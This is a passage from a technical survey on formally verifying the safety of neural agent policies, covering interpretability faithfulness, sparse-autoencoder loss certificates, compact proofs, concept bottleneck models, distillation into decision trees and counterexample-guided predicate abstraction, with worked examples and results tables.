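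Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but dispute its importance. They argue that even a contrived match gives real control over the network, but that a good explanation must also predict what the network does with new inputs, and a contrived map is unlikely to help with that. They add that such maps were hard to learn in practice, since even multi-layered flexible maps failed for one algorithm. This reply is convincing only if the new inputs differ enough from the training examples. When Sutter and colleagues measured agreement on held-out examples, the random models still passed, but those examples were of the same kind as the training examples. For an agent, a useful test would include the rare, dangerous situations that the safety claim is about.

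Allowing only linear maps doesn't fully solve the problem either, according to *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026). The paper shows that such a map can join two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes the inputs and another that steers the output. In one of its thought experiments, the first direction is a neuron with no effect on anything.

The same trick works on the braking robot. Suppose its network has a neuron c that is 1 for red obstacles and −1 for blue ones, but feeds into nothing. The robot brakes when another activation, b, is greater than 0. A 45-degree rotation turns c and b into u = (c + b)/√2 and w = (c − b)/√2. Suppose b = −0.5 in both a state with a red obstacle and a state with a blue one, so the robot accelerates in both. Copying u from the red state into the blue one, while keeping w, raises b to 0.5, and the robot brakes. An experimenter could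 conclude that the policy brakes for red obstacles, even though it ignores color.

Researchers looked for a "carry the one" feature in how the language model Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers. Copying the feature's value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone had failed to find such a feature, but a slightly more flexible linear map found one that changed answers as predicted. But when the researchers deleted the two dimensions the map used, the model still added correctly 98.8% of the time, compared with 99.1% before. Deleting random pairs of dimensions left an average accuracy of 99.12%. The model therefore seems to hardly need this feature, although other parts of the network may have compensated for the deletion.

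Researchers disagree about when such a result is misleading. Makelov and colleagues described a similar illusion in 2024, in which one of the joined directions has no effect on the output. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation can overlap with directions that later layers ignore, so an intervention that uses these directions isn't necessarily wrong. Sutter and colleagues answer that joining two causally unrelated directions is unfaithful whether or not the network ignores one of them.

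A proof requires only that the description and the policy choose the same actions, so in principle a verifier doesn't need to resolve this dispute. But researchers can't compare the two in every state, so they rely on the supposed mechanism to predict the policy's actions in the states they haven't checked. High intervention accuracy is weak evidence for those predictions if a parasitic feature can achieve it too.

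### A certificate for sparse autoencoders

Replacing a layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction tests all the features at once. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) turn this test into a statistical guarantee for language models in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* They measure a model's loss on each token in bits, as −log₂ of the probability the model gave the correct next token. They average each prediction with a uniform distribution over all tokens, which keeps the losses within a range of width Δ, about 17 bits for Llama-3-8B.

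Let M be the original model and S the same model running on the SAE's reconstruction of one layer. R stands for average loss over all text from some source. The derivation has four steps:

1. On any text, the loss of M is at most the loss of S plus the difference between the two. Averaging gives R(M) ≤ R(S) + ε, where ε is the average size of the difference, or reconstruction loss gap.
2. A proxy P works like S but can use only a fixed pool of features, namely those that ranked among the 64 strongest somewhere in a separate set of calibration texts. P and S differ only if a new text needs a feature outside the pool. This happens with probability η and changes the loss by at most Δ, so R(S) ≤ R(P) + Δη.
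3. Together, these give R(M) ≤ R(P) + ε + Δη.
4. Researchers can only estimate the three quantities on the right, using N sequences that played no part in the calibration. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of N independent, bounded values is likely to be from the true average. Dividing the permitted failure probability δ equally among the three estimates adds a sampling error of 2Δ√(ln(3/δ)/2N) + Δ√(ln(6/δ)/2N).

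For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, with N = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the four terms are 6.206, 0.915, 0.049 and 0.748 bits. They add up to about 7.92 bits, so with 95% confidence the original model's average loss is at most about that much. A uniform guess would have a loss of 16.97 bits, and Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count any bound below that as informative.

| Model and layer | Loss of the model | Loss of the proxy | Certificate, N = 10,000 | Loss of a uniform guess |
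|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layer 6 | 7.19 | 7.39 | 8.28 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B, layer 12 | 5.94 | 6.41 | 7.72 | 17.97 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 30 | 5.30 | 6.21 | 7.92 | 16.97 |

Testing the model directly also bounds its loss, at 5.50 bits for Llama with the same sample size. The certificate is useful because it measures how much of the model's predictive ability remains when everything passes through the features.

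In Llama, how well the features capture what the policy acts on depends heavily on the layer. The next table shows the certificate that would remain with unlimited evaluation data, and how often S and M rank the same token first.

| Llama-3-8B layer | Reconstruction loss gap (bits) | Certificate with unlimited data (bits) | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.42 | 26.29 | 0.8% |
| 8 | 9.86 | 25.24 | 0.0% |
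| 12 | 6.84 | 19.32 | 14.7% |
| 16 | 5.45 | 17.05 | 18.1% |
| 20 | 3.45 | 12.52 | 36.2% |
| 24 | 2.61 | 10.72 | 46.6% |
| 28 | 2.56 | 10.55 | 49.6% |
| 30 | 0.92 | 7.17 | 67.0% |

No amount of data can produce an informative certificate for layers 4 to 16 of Llama. Reconstructions are worse in the early layers, and later layers amplify the errors. This pattern may not hold for other models, since the certificates for GPT-2 Small barely changed across six layers between 0 and 10. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal tested Gemma-2B at only one layer. The Llama SAE also normally keeps 192 features active, and cutting this to 64 may explain part of its gap.

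An informative certificate is a weak standard for an agent. Layer 20 meets it, although the reconstruction changes the model's first choice at almost two-thirds of positions. At layer 30, the reconstruction still changes a third of them. If those choices were a robot's actions, the proxy would not accurately describe the policy.

The certificate also doesn't depend on what the features mean, so swapping the labels "pedestrian" and "tree" wouldn't change any of its numbers. It applies only to independent samples from the source the researchers tested, but an agent's successive states aren't independent, and changing the policy changes which states the agent encounters.

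### One unsafe action in 10,000 steps

Suppose a description matches a robot's policy in 9,999 of every 10,000 steps. In the other step, the description predicts braking, but the robot accelerates toward a person. At ten decisions per second, this happens about once every 17 minutes.

Averaging the loss gap over all steps almost completely hides a large gap in a rare dangerous step. Suppose the gap is 16.97 bits, the maximum possible, in one dangerous step out of about 10,000, and zero in the others. The average gap is then 0.0017 bits, less than 1/500 of the gap at Llama's layer 30. With Hoeffding's inequality, reducing the sampling error in ε to that size would take about 240 million samples.

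Counting disagreements directly is much more efficient. A test of 10,000 independent steps has a 37% chance of missing the dangerous case. If about 30,000 such steps show no disagreement, an engineer can be 95% confident that the disagreement rate is below 1 in 10,000. But a rate just below that would still allow an unsafe action about every 17 minutes.

A higher rate of disagreement does not always mean more danger. A description may disagree with the policy in 1% of steps only because the robot sometimes brakes slightly earlier than the description predicts. A safety claim therefore needs either a bound that holds in every state the claim covers or a separate argument about the states where the description and the policy disagree.

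### Bounds that hold for every input in a region

Ladner and Althoff, whose synonym tests showed how easily active features change, also developed a worst-case counterpart to the SAE certificate. They start with a region of activations in one layer, which surrounds the activations produced by a sentence and variants of it with synonyms. They then look for the smallest bound they can prove on the error in any coordinate of the SAE's reconstruction across that region. They build a network that outputs the difference between the activations and their reconstruction, and use a neural network verifier to bound that output over the whole region.

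In GPT-2, the proven error bound was below 1 at layer 1 but rose in later layers. Attacks that searched for bad cases also found larger errors in those layers, so the increase isn't just a weakness of the verifier. When Ladner and Althoff retrained an SAE at layer 6 to reduce the error over whole regions instead of single points, the proven bound fell by about 90%. Yet they could prove for only two or three of the 20 most active features that the feature would stay in the top 20 throughout a region. They attribute this mainly to the fragility of the language model itself.

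Even with a bound on activations, a verifier would still have to show that no error of size r can change what the policy does, which means analyzing the rest of the network. Ladner and Althoff propose to link guarantees for successive layers into one for the whole model, but at layer 6 their regions are about five times too small for this to work. They also warn that an accurate SAE could lack a feature for an unsafe concept, so nobody reading its features would notice the concept.

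The circuits in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* come closer to what a verifier needs, because they are guaranteed to agree with the whole vision network within a certified region of inputs. The algorithms can also certify that this agreement holds when activations outside the circuit vary over a continuous range. A circuit with these guarantees could replace the network in a proof, but only for inputs in the certified region.

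### Turning an explanation into a proof

If researchers understand how a network works, they should be able to prove things about it without trying every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests this idea on 151 small transformers, each with a single attention layer. Each network has to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and their average accuracy is 99.92%.

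All 151 models work similarly. The attention layer gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the integer just below it, so the largest gets most of the weight, and then copies the numbers it attends to into the output. To turn this explanation into a proof, Gross and colleagues assume that whatever the explanation leaves out behaves as badly as possible, which gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy over all 16.8 million inputs. They wrote 102 proof strategies, which use the explanation to different degrees.

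| Strategy | Approximate operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only simplified inputs | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also bound parts of the network separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for shared variables | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second strategy uses the mathematical fact that if one of these networks is correct on certain simpler inputs, each containing at most three different numbers from the original input, it is also correct on the original. This reduces the work by a factor of about four million. The proof still does not cover about 790,000 inputs. The networks get most of these inputs right, but a safety claim about the inputs would need another argument.

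The correction in the third strategy shows how worst-case reasoning loses precision. Suppose a proof needs the minimum of f(x, y) + g(y, z). Minimizing the two terms separately takes little computation, but it lets y take one value in f and another in g, which can't happen in the network. If g depends mostly on y, the researchers can add its average over z to f and minimize only the small remainder separately. They knew where to do this because they had learned from the explanation which quantities barely vary. Among proofs of the same type, the bound was also tighter when the explanation was more faithful, that is, when the network's attention matched it more closely.

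Small unexplained errors are the main obstacle. One matrix in the explanation is the product of several others, and a very simple approximation of that product is accurate. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each factor separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

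For example, suppose 100 parts of a network each contribute an unexplained error of 0.01 to the difference between the scores for "brake" and "accelerate". If the signs are random, the total error is usually around 0.1, but in the worst case, where all the signs match, it is 1. If "brake" leads by 0.5, the errors almost never change the action, but a proof that can't rule out the worst case fails. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel. They suggest estimating the typical total instead, but this would give up the guarantee.

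*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs mainly as a way to grade explanations, since a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound and a shorter proof. Later work has produced useful bounds for transformers that perform modular addition and other group operations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) takes the same view of crosscoders, which are relatives of SAEs, and says the key bottleneck for larger models is that each proof must be written by hand. Generative AI may ease this, since Ladner and Althoff already used it to help formalize their proofs in Lean, but writing proofs faster wouldn't stop unexplained errors from compounding.

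### Keeping the network in the transition test

Premise 3 isn't needed if the transition test includes the network itself, as in policy predicate abstraction. In that case, predicates that omit something the policy acts on can cause false alarms but not a false proof.

A verifier can also use a description that allows more than one action. For the braking robot, the description "brake at distances up to 2, accelerate from 4 upward, and do either at 3" covers both the original policy and the one with motion blur. Someone has to prove that the policy always takes an allowed action, but this is a claim about single decisions and needs no model of the environment. The proof about whole runs can then use the description in place of the policy. The description's extra actions can only add arrows, so the method remains sound.

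This description is again less precise, so the verifier reports that the robot may reach d = 3, v = 2, accelerate and crash. The warning is correct for the policy with motion blur but false for the original one. Removing the false alarm takes a description that requires braking at a distance of 3, which can be proved only for the original policy.

Both approaches still require a solver to analyze the network, and even checking single decisions is difficult for a large network that takes camera images as input. Researchers can avoid needing a separate description by building policies that can act only through named concepts.

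## Policies built to decide through named concepts

A concept bottleneck is a layer in which a network predicts named concepts, such as "person ahead", before it produces an output. If the later layers receive only these predictions, the concepts capture everything the policy acts on, so premise 3 is true by design. Researchers can also train a small decision tree or program to imitate an ordinary trained network, then verify the imitation. Both approaches give the verifier a decision rule much easier to analyze than a large network. A proof about that rule applies to the agent only if the predicted concepts match the world and the agent follows the rule.

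### Concept policy models

Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) introduced concept policy models in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In these models, the first layers turn an observation into activations, a concept layer turns the activations into concept values, and the last layers use those values to choose an action. During training, a function written by an expert supplies the correct concept values, and the training loss penalizes wrong predictions. Some models also have a residual, a group of unnamed activations that the last layers receive alongside the concept values.

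The researchers trained robots to defend a location in a game of tag. A robot removes an opponent by tagging it from close range while facing it, and the defenders lose if any attacker reaches the location. The five concepts are whether an opponent is in range, which strategy the attackers are following, which opponent to pursue, and the relative orientation and position of each opponent. Models without a residual used all five. Models with a residual used only the first three, so information about orientation and position had to pass through the residual.

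The table shows how often the defenders won. In the "corrected" columns, the correct value replaced every wrong concept prediction during the game.

| Game | Five concepts, no residual | Corrected | Three concepts and a residual | Corrected | No concept layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 against 2, simulated | 83% | 84% | 51% | 55% | 19% |
| 3 against 3, simulated | 74% | 80% | 55% | 57% | 16% |
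| 5 against 5, simulated | 78% | 86% | 32% | 40% | 31% |
| 2 against 2, real robots | 25% | 95% | 10% | 0% | 35% |

In simulation, the concept layer improved performance, probably because the expert's concepts contain almost everything a defender needs to know. When the researchers removed orientation and position without adding a residual, the win rate in the smallest game fell from 83% to 23%.

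The real robots' speeds and accelerations differed from those in the simulation, and the concept predictions became much worse. The model without a residual got the attackers' strategy wrong 53% of the time, up from 7%. Correcting its concepts raised its win rate from 25% to 95%, so its last layers produced good actions when given the right values. Correcting concepts did not help the model with a residual, since nobody could correct the information in the residual. A proof about the last layers would have been valid with or without the corrections, even though the robots lost most of their games without them. Corrections also require a source of correct values, which a robot working from camera images usually lacks.

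### What a proof about the last layers covers

A bottleneck is easiest to verify when each concept is strictly true or false. With 12 concepts, the layers after it can receive only 2¹² = 4,096 inputs. If those layers have no memory, a verifier can run them on every input and list the resulting actions, without analyzing the layers that process the image. The list describes exactly how the policy acts on its predicted concepts.

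However, it doesn't show whether the predictions are correct. The robot with motion blur would still crash if it braked whenever it predicted "near", because that prediction is wrong at (3, 2). The bottleneck guarantees premise 3 but not premise 2, which is that the truth conditions match the labels.

### Concepts that carry more than their names

Many models pass their last layers a number for each concept instead of a truth value. Suppose a robot's "near" value is 0.9 for a near red obstacle, 0.7 for a near blue one and 0.1 for anything far away. With a threshold of 0.5, the concept is correct every time. But the value also differs by color, and the last layers can use that difference. If they brake only when the value is above 0.8, the robot will run into blue obstacles even though its concept accuracy is 100%.

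This is called leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) explains that leakage can be difficult to detect because it doesn't directly affect a model's performance. *CBM-Bench* (2026) measures it for each concept as

max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

Here ĉ is the predicted concept, c is its true value and y is the output to be predicted. I is the information that one quantity carries about another, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about y. If far, near red and near blue obstacles are equally common and y is the robot's action, the true value of "near" carries 27% of the information about the action and the predicted value carries all of it, so the leakage score is 0.73.

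In another test, *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrains a model after shuffling the concept labels among the images. The shuffled labels contain no information about the output, so a model that still predicts the output well must get that information another way. In these experiments, one model leaked strongly because its last layer predicted the class from continuous concept values, while another showed no sign of leakage.

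Converting each prediction to true or false before passing it on removes the leak in the robot example. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this step as an ad hoc bottleneck. The conversion limits how much information gets through but not what the information is about. If "door open" rarely matters to the robot, training could turn that concept into a signal for red obstacles. The verifier's list of actions would still be correct, but the name "door open" would be wrong.

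A low leakage score also doesn't show that decisions depend on the concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a score of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck and 0.002 for a design called ECBM. ECBM scores low because it predicts the output from the image instead of from its concepts. A residual also lets a model bypass its concepts, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats it as a direct route for leakage.

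Zabounidis and colleagues reduce the correlation between the residual and the concepts, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For example, if x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then x² is uncorrelated with x, even though x determines x². Even a residual that is independent of the concepts can still change the action.

### Choosing enough concepts

Without a residual, a policy performs worse if its concepts leave out something that matters to its decisions. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026) bound this loss in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*. If the long-term value of any action differs by at most ε between states with the same concept values, the best policy that uses the concepts loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² in value, where γ is the weight given to reward one step later. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 20,000ε, so it is informative only when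 ε is tiny.

In the experiments, performance depended on both the number of concepts and their accuracy. On a scale from 0 to 100, policies for balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) scored 77 with three concepts predicted at 95% accuracy, but at most 38 with two concepts and at most 43 when the predictions were 85% accurate. In MiniGrid, where an agent fetches a key and unlocks a door, 95% accuracy was enough for a score of 93.

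Average accuracy gives no worst-case guarantee. Raman and colleagues prove that if errors can occur in any state, even nearly perfect predictors can confuse the two states whose action values differ most.

*Prism* (2026) found that adding a concept bottleneck to a Go agent did not measurably weaken its play. Replacing the concept assigned to a position with another changed the agent's move in 69.4% of 2,500 tests, which is good evidence that the concepts influence its play.

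Defining and labeling concepts also takes work. *CDE* (2025) describes two later systems that reduce this work but still need predefined concepts. SCoBots extracts concepts about objects and their relations, which experts then prune, and LICORICE gets labels from a vision-language model.

### Rules that a model checker can read

The last part of a bottleneck model can be a set of explicit rules. *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) presents such a model, called CMR. It learns a small set of rules, each listing the concepts that must be true or false for the answer to be "yes". For each image, one neural network predicts the concepts and another selects a rule, which the model applies to those concepts by ordinary logic.

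Suppose the braking robot has learned the rules "brake if near" and "brake if near and not stopped". Let c₁ mean "near", c₂ mean "stopped" and y mean "brake", and let s₁ and s₂ indicate which rule the network selects. The robot then satisfies

(s₁ ⊕ s₂) ∧ (y ⇔ (s₁ ∧ c₁) ∨ (s₂ ∧ c₁ ∧ ¬c₂))

where ⊕ means that exactly one of the two is true. A model checker, a program that tests whether a system has a stated property, can try every combination of truth values. Because it allows either rule in every situation, whatever it proves holds no matter which one the network selects.

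| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| If the robot brakes, it is near | Proved |
| If the robot is near and moving, it brakes | Proved |
| If the robot is near, it brakes | Fails if the robot has stopped and the network selects the second rule |

This failure could cause a crash. From (2, 0), a robot that always uses the second rule accelerates to (1, 1), brakes to (1, 0), then accelerates again and hits the obstacle. Debot and colleagues checked simpler properties of image classifiers, such as never labeling hair as wavy when the concept "bald" is true.

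Debot, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) extended CMR to H-CMR in *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning*. H-CMR also uses rules to derive some concepts from others, so "danger in front" could follow from "pedestrian present". A model checker could therefore also test constraints between concepts, such as that a bird with black wings never has white wings. The paper explains how to do this but reports no verification experiment, and it tests H-CMR only on image classification. To verify an agent's runs, someone would still have to bound how the concepts change after each action (premise 5).

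The network that selects CMR's rules can also bypass the concepts, because it takes the whole image as input. Debot and colleagues prove that it can produce any answer if the model has the rules "always yes", "yes if every concept is true" and "yes if every concept is false". To answer "no", it selects one of the last two rules that does not apply.

The CMR paper presents this flexibility as an advantage because it keeps the model accurate when the concepts are incomplete. On a set of celebrity portraits, CMR was 63% accurate, close to the 65% of a network without concepts, while a bottleneck followed by a neural network reached 50%. But with those three rules, a model checker could not prove any connection between the concepts and the answer. The bypass makes proofs fail, but it cannot cause the checker to prove a false claim about the model.

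*Neural DNF-MT*, by Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025), describes a policy network that engineers can convert into a logic program. The network's inputs are close to 1 for true and −1 for false, and each "and" node computes tanh(Σwᵢxᵢ + β), where β is the largest |wᵢ| minus the sum of all the |wᵢ|. For example, a node with weights of 6 for "near" and −6 for "stopped" represents "near and not stopped", and its β is −6. If the robot is near and moving, the node outputs tanh(6), or almost 1. In every other case the input to tanh is −6 or less, so the output is almost −1.

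After training, Baugh and colleagues round the weights to −6, 0 or 6 and replace tanh with a sharp step. For policies without randomness, they round in a way that keeps the agent's learned path the same. The resulting program closely approximates the original network. People can edit the program and turn it back into a network. If the agent runs this converted version, a proof about the program's decisions applies directly to the agent.

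### Distilling a network into a tree or program

Distillation trains a simple "student" to imitate a trained "expert" network. If the student learns only from the expert's runs, its mistakes can take it to states those runs didn't cover. DAgger, a common method, lets the student act, records what the expert would do in each state the student reaches, and retrains the student on all the data collected so far.

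Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) distilled about 40,000 policies in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. The distilled policies were linear formulas, decision trees and small neural networks. They almost always matched the reward of the expert they imitated on simple control tasks, but on average they earned less than the expert on simulated walking robots and Atari games.

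The best type of student depended on the task. In LunarLander, where a spacecraft has to land, policies could be simplified up to a point without losing reward, and a small neural network offered the best compromise between simplicity and reward. In Pong, a tree offered the best compromise. No student solved Seaquest, whose state consists of 180 numbers, even though the policies received object positions instead of pixels.

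Kohler and colleagues also measured how long it takes to verify single decisions, for example that a lander close to the ground never pushes itself downward. Verification took longer for larger neural networks, as theory predicts. They didn't time the verification of trees, because it requires different software and the comparison would have been unfair, so the study doesn't show how much time a tree saves.

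*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) measured how much reward is lost in distillation and tested trees trained directly on the task.

| Task | Original network | Distilled tree, depth 5 | Distilled tree, depth 8 | Tree trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 446 | 476 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −71 | −97 | −75 | −80 |
| LunarLander | 256 | −197 | −150 | −57 |

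The deeper trees perform almost as well as the network on CartPole and Acrobot, so an engineer could reasonably use them in its place. In LunarLander, solving the task requires a reward of about 200, so none of these trees would be an acceptable replacement.

Even a tree that performs well needs to be verified over whole runs. In 2018, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama distilled CartPole policies into trees and proved them correct for the first 10 steps. In *VESPA*, König and colleagues confirmed this result but found unsafe states at later steps. They also describe work that combines policy predicate abstraction with a solver designed for trees to verify runs of any length.

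### How far a proof about a tree covers the network

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) distilled the networks that control teams of drones into decision trees. The drones move on a 20-by-20 grid, exchange messages from a set of 128, and try to capture three targets. For teams of five, the trees chose the same action as the networks in 97.9% of test cases. Agreement was only 78.2% when the trees used raw observations without hand-designed features such as distances and message counts. Each tree has about 1,800 branching points, so reading one in full would take a long time.

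Farooq and Iqbal translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that computes the probabilities of events, and checked 18 properties. The model satisfied 16 of them, including all five safety properties. They then measured some of the same properties by running the original networks in 10,000 simulated episodes.

| Property | Required | Tree model | Original network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any drones collide | At most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
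| A drone crosses the boundary | At most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Drones keep their minimum distance | At least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Drones capture all targets in time | At least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Drones coordinate a capture | At least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |

The safety results are close, partly because few of the disagreements could cause a collision. Only 7% occurred when another drone was within two squares.

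The agreement rate alone doesn't guarantee such a close match. If the tree and the network disagree in a share ε of steps, the network's chance of failure over H steps is at most the tree's chance plus Hε. For collisions, that gives 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2, which is useless as a bound because probabilities can't exceed 1. Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge this and rely on the simulations instead. The bound would be 1% or lower only if the tree and the network disagreed in at most about one step in 29,000.

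The PRISM model also only approximates the trees. It covers two drones at a time and uses estimates from 1,000 recorded runs for the behavior of the others. Farooq and Iqbal say the resulting error is at most 0.08 percentage points per pair, or 1.68 points for the 21 pairs in a team of seven. They say the collision risk would still be well below 1%, but an error of 1.68 points is larger than that limit. They propose replacing the single estimated probabilities with ranges, which they expect to raise the computed collision risk from 0.3% to about 0.8%.

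The simulations are therefore better evidence about the original networks than the analysis of the trees is. The analysis would be more useful if the drones ran the trees instead of the networks, since disagreements between the two would no longer matter. The team might then capture all its targets slightly less often. A proof would still require a sound bound on how the other drones behave, as well as suitable predicates, and Farooq and Iqbal had to design all 50 candidate features by hand.

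## Finding predicates automatically from failed proofs

A verifier can derive new predicates from its own failed proofs, so that nobody has to design them by hand. The usual method is counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), which engineers had long used on software when Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann adapted it to neural policies in 2023. It repeats four steps:

1. Build the abstract graph for the current predicates.
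2. Search the graph for a path from a starting abstract state to an unsafe one. If there is none, the policy is safe.
3. Test whether a real run follows the path. If one does, the policy is unsafe.
4. If none does, the path is a spurious counterexample. Add predicates that help rule it out, and return to step 1.

### How the loop finds "room to stop"

The proof for the braking robot needed the predicate "room to stop" (d ≥ v), which a person had to think of. The loop can find this predicate without help by computing weakest preconditions. A condition's weakest precondition is what must be true before a step for the condition to be true after it. The verifier computes it by replacing each variable in the condition with the formula for the variable's value after the step.

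When the robot brakes at a speed v of at least 1, its speed becomes v − 1 and its distance changes from d to d − (v − 1). It crashes if d − (v − 1) ≤ 0, or equivalently d ≤ v − 1. For whole numbers, this is the negation of d ≥ v.

The table shows the whole loop for a robot that starts at (6, 0), when "crashed" is the only predicate that a person supplies.

| Round | Unsafe path in the graph | Why no real run follows it | New predicates |
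|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brake from a speed of at least 1 and crash | The robot starts at speed 0 | v ≥ 1 |
| 2 | Accelerate, then brake and crash | These actions lead from (6, 0) to (5, 1) and (5, 0) | d ≤ v − 1 and d ≤ 2v + 1 |
| 3 | None | | |

In round 2, the verifier pulls "crashed" back through both steps of the path. Pulling it back through the braking step gives d ≤ v − 1. Pulling that back through the acceleration step gives d − (v + 1) ≤ (v + 1) − 1, or d ≤ 2v + 1, which is true when accelerating would leave the robot without room to stop. The proof doesn't need this predicate, but keeping it is harmless.

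The predicate "room to stop" follows from the definition of a crash and the way the robot moves, so the verifier didn't have to interpret the policy to find it. The policy only determined which arrows were in the graph.

### When the network picks another action

In ordinary predicate abstraction, a path is spurious only if the environment makes it impossible. With a neural policy, a path that the environment allows can still be spurious if the network picks a different action at some point.

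For example, the search in round 2 could have returned a longer path, in which the robot accelerates three times, then brakes and crashes. The robot's motion allows this, through (6, 0), (5, 1), (3, 2), (1, 2) and (0, 1), but the policy brakes at (3, 2) instead of accelerating. The graph contains the path because (3, 2) shares an abstract state with (4, 2), where the policy does accelerate. The concrete state that justifies an arrow, here (4, 2), is called its witness.

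The ideal new predicate would describe exactly where the network switches from one action to the other. For this robot, that is d ≤ 3. In a trained network, each neuron can add another case to the description, and Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann leave a precise one to future work. They use two approximations:

- **Concretization exclusion** separates the failed state from every other state. For (3, 2), it adds d ≤ 2, d ≥ 4, v ≤ 1 and v ≥ 3.
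- **Witness splitting** separates the failed state only from the witness. The states (3, 2) and (4, 2) differ only in distance, so it adds d < 4, which is the predicate "near". With (6, 2) as the witness, it would add d < 6 and might need more rounds to reach the real boundary.

The verifier then pulls the new predicates back through the earlier steps of the path, as it did with "crashed".

Testing a path exactly would require a solver to consider every run that could follow it, with one copy of the network for each step. The verifier avoids this by picking a single run that the environment allows and evaluating the network on each state in that run. If the network picks a different action at any of these states, the verifier refines the predicates, although another run might still follow the same path. This shortcut cannot produce a wrong verdict, because the verifier reports "unsafe" only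 when the network itself chooses every action in a run that ends badly, and "safe" only when the graph has no unsafe path.

Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann also prove that the loop always ends. Each refinement separates at least two concrete states that previously shared an abstract state, and there are only finitely many concrete states. In the worst case, the loop ends with one abstract state for each concrete state, so the theorem doesn't guarantee an answer in a practical amount of time.

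### What the loop has proved

The 2023 tests covered 27 policies for the planning tasks from 2022, without Racetrack, with the same network sizes and 12-hour limit. These are the results with witness splitting:

| Task | Policies | Safe | Unsafe | Unresolved | Time for a safety proof | Predicates in the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 9 seconds to 7 hours | 19 to 29 |
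| 6 blocks | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 minutes to 1.6 hours | 34 to 42 |
| 8 blocks | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 8.1 hours | 64 |
| 8-puzzle | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 11.1 and 11.7 hours | 123 and 128 |
| Transport | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | | |
| Total | 27 | 14 | 6 | 7 | | |

Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann also translated the policies into the input language of nuXmv, a general-purpose model checker, and ran several of its algorithms. None of the algorithms proved any policy safe, although most can prove safety in principle. All six unsafe policies can fail within four steps. On three of them, nuXmv found the failure 10 to 100 times faster than the new loop. On the other three, all from Transport, the loop took 1 to 64 seconds, and the fastest nuXmv algorithm took about 11 to 190 times as long.

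Concretization exclusion was faster than witness splitting on 11 policies, mostly easy ones, but it left three more unresolved. A simple search rule made a much bigger difference. Under this rule, the search explores abstract states in order of how many predicates would have to change truth value to match the unsafe condition. Without it, witness splitting failed to resolve seven policies that it otherwise could.

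In the 14 safety proofs, only about a quarter of the rounds (81 of 329) added predicates because of the network's choices. Most of the others dealt with paths that the environment rules out. Knowing exactly what the network responds to would therefore help with only a minority of the false alarms in these tasks.

The loop also works for policies that aren't neural networks, as long as some solver can carry out the transition test. In *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues applied it to policies that add up the outputs of up to 30 decision trees for each action. They trained the trees to imitate neural policies, and the trees usually matched the neural policies' reward. Verifying the trees was often orders of magnitude faster than verifying the networks, and in some cases took seconds when verifying the network had timed out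 after 12 hours.

They also tested policies for a Turtlebot, a small robot that uses laser sensors to avoid obstacles, and checked whether the robot ever drives into an obstacle that starts K steps away. For one safe neural policy, the verification time stayed constant as K grew, because the loop kept finding the same small reason for safety. The proof that the loop always ends doesn't apply to this task, because the sensor readings are real numbers and there are infinitely many states.

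Another Turtlebot network was unsafe, but the trees that imitated it were safe because they turned the robot at the last step instead of driving it into the wall. Jain and colleagues call this a coincidence of training. It shows why a safety proof for an imitation doesn't extend to the original policy.

### Choosing predicates by explaining the network

Witness splitting adds a predicate for every variable in which the failed state and the witness differ, even if the network ignores some of these variables, so a few rounds can add many predicates. For one policy that stacks eight blocks, the network's choices caused 6 of 36 rounds on average, but those rounds added 27 of the 62 predicates.

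Vinzent, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, tried to choose these predicates by explaining the network's decisions. They adapted VeriX, a method from explainable AI that finds which parts of an input determine a network's output. Their version has three steps:

1. Start at the witness and go through the variables, from those that affect the network's outputs least to those that affect them most.
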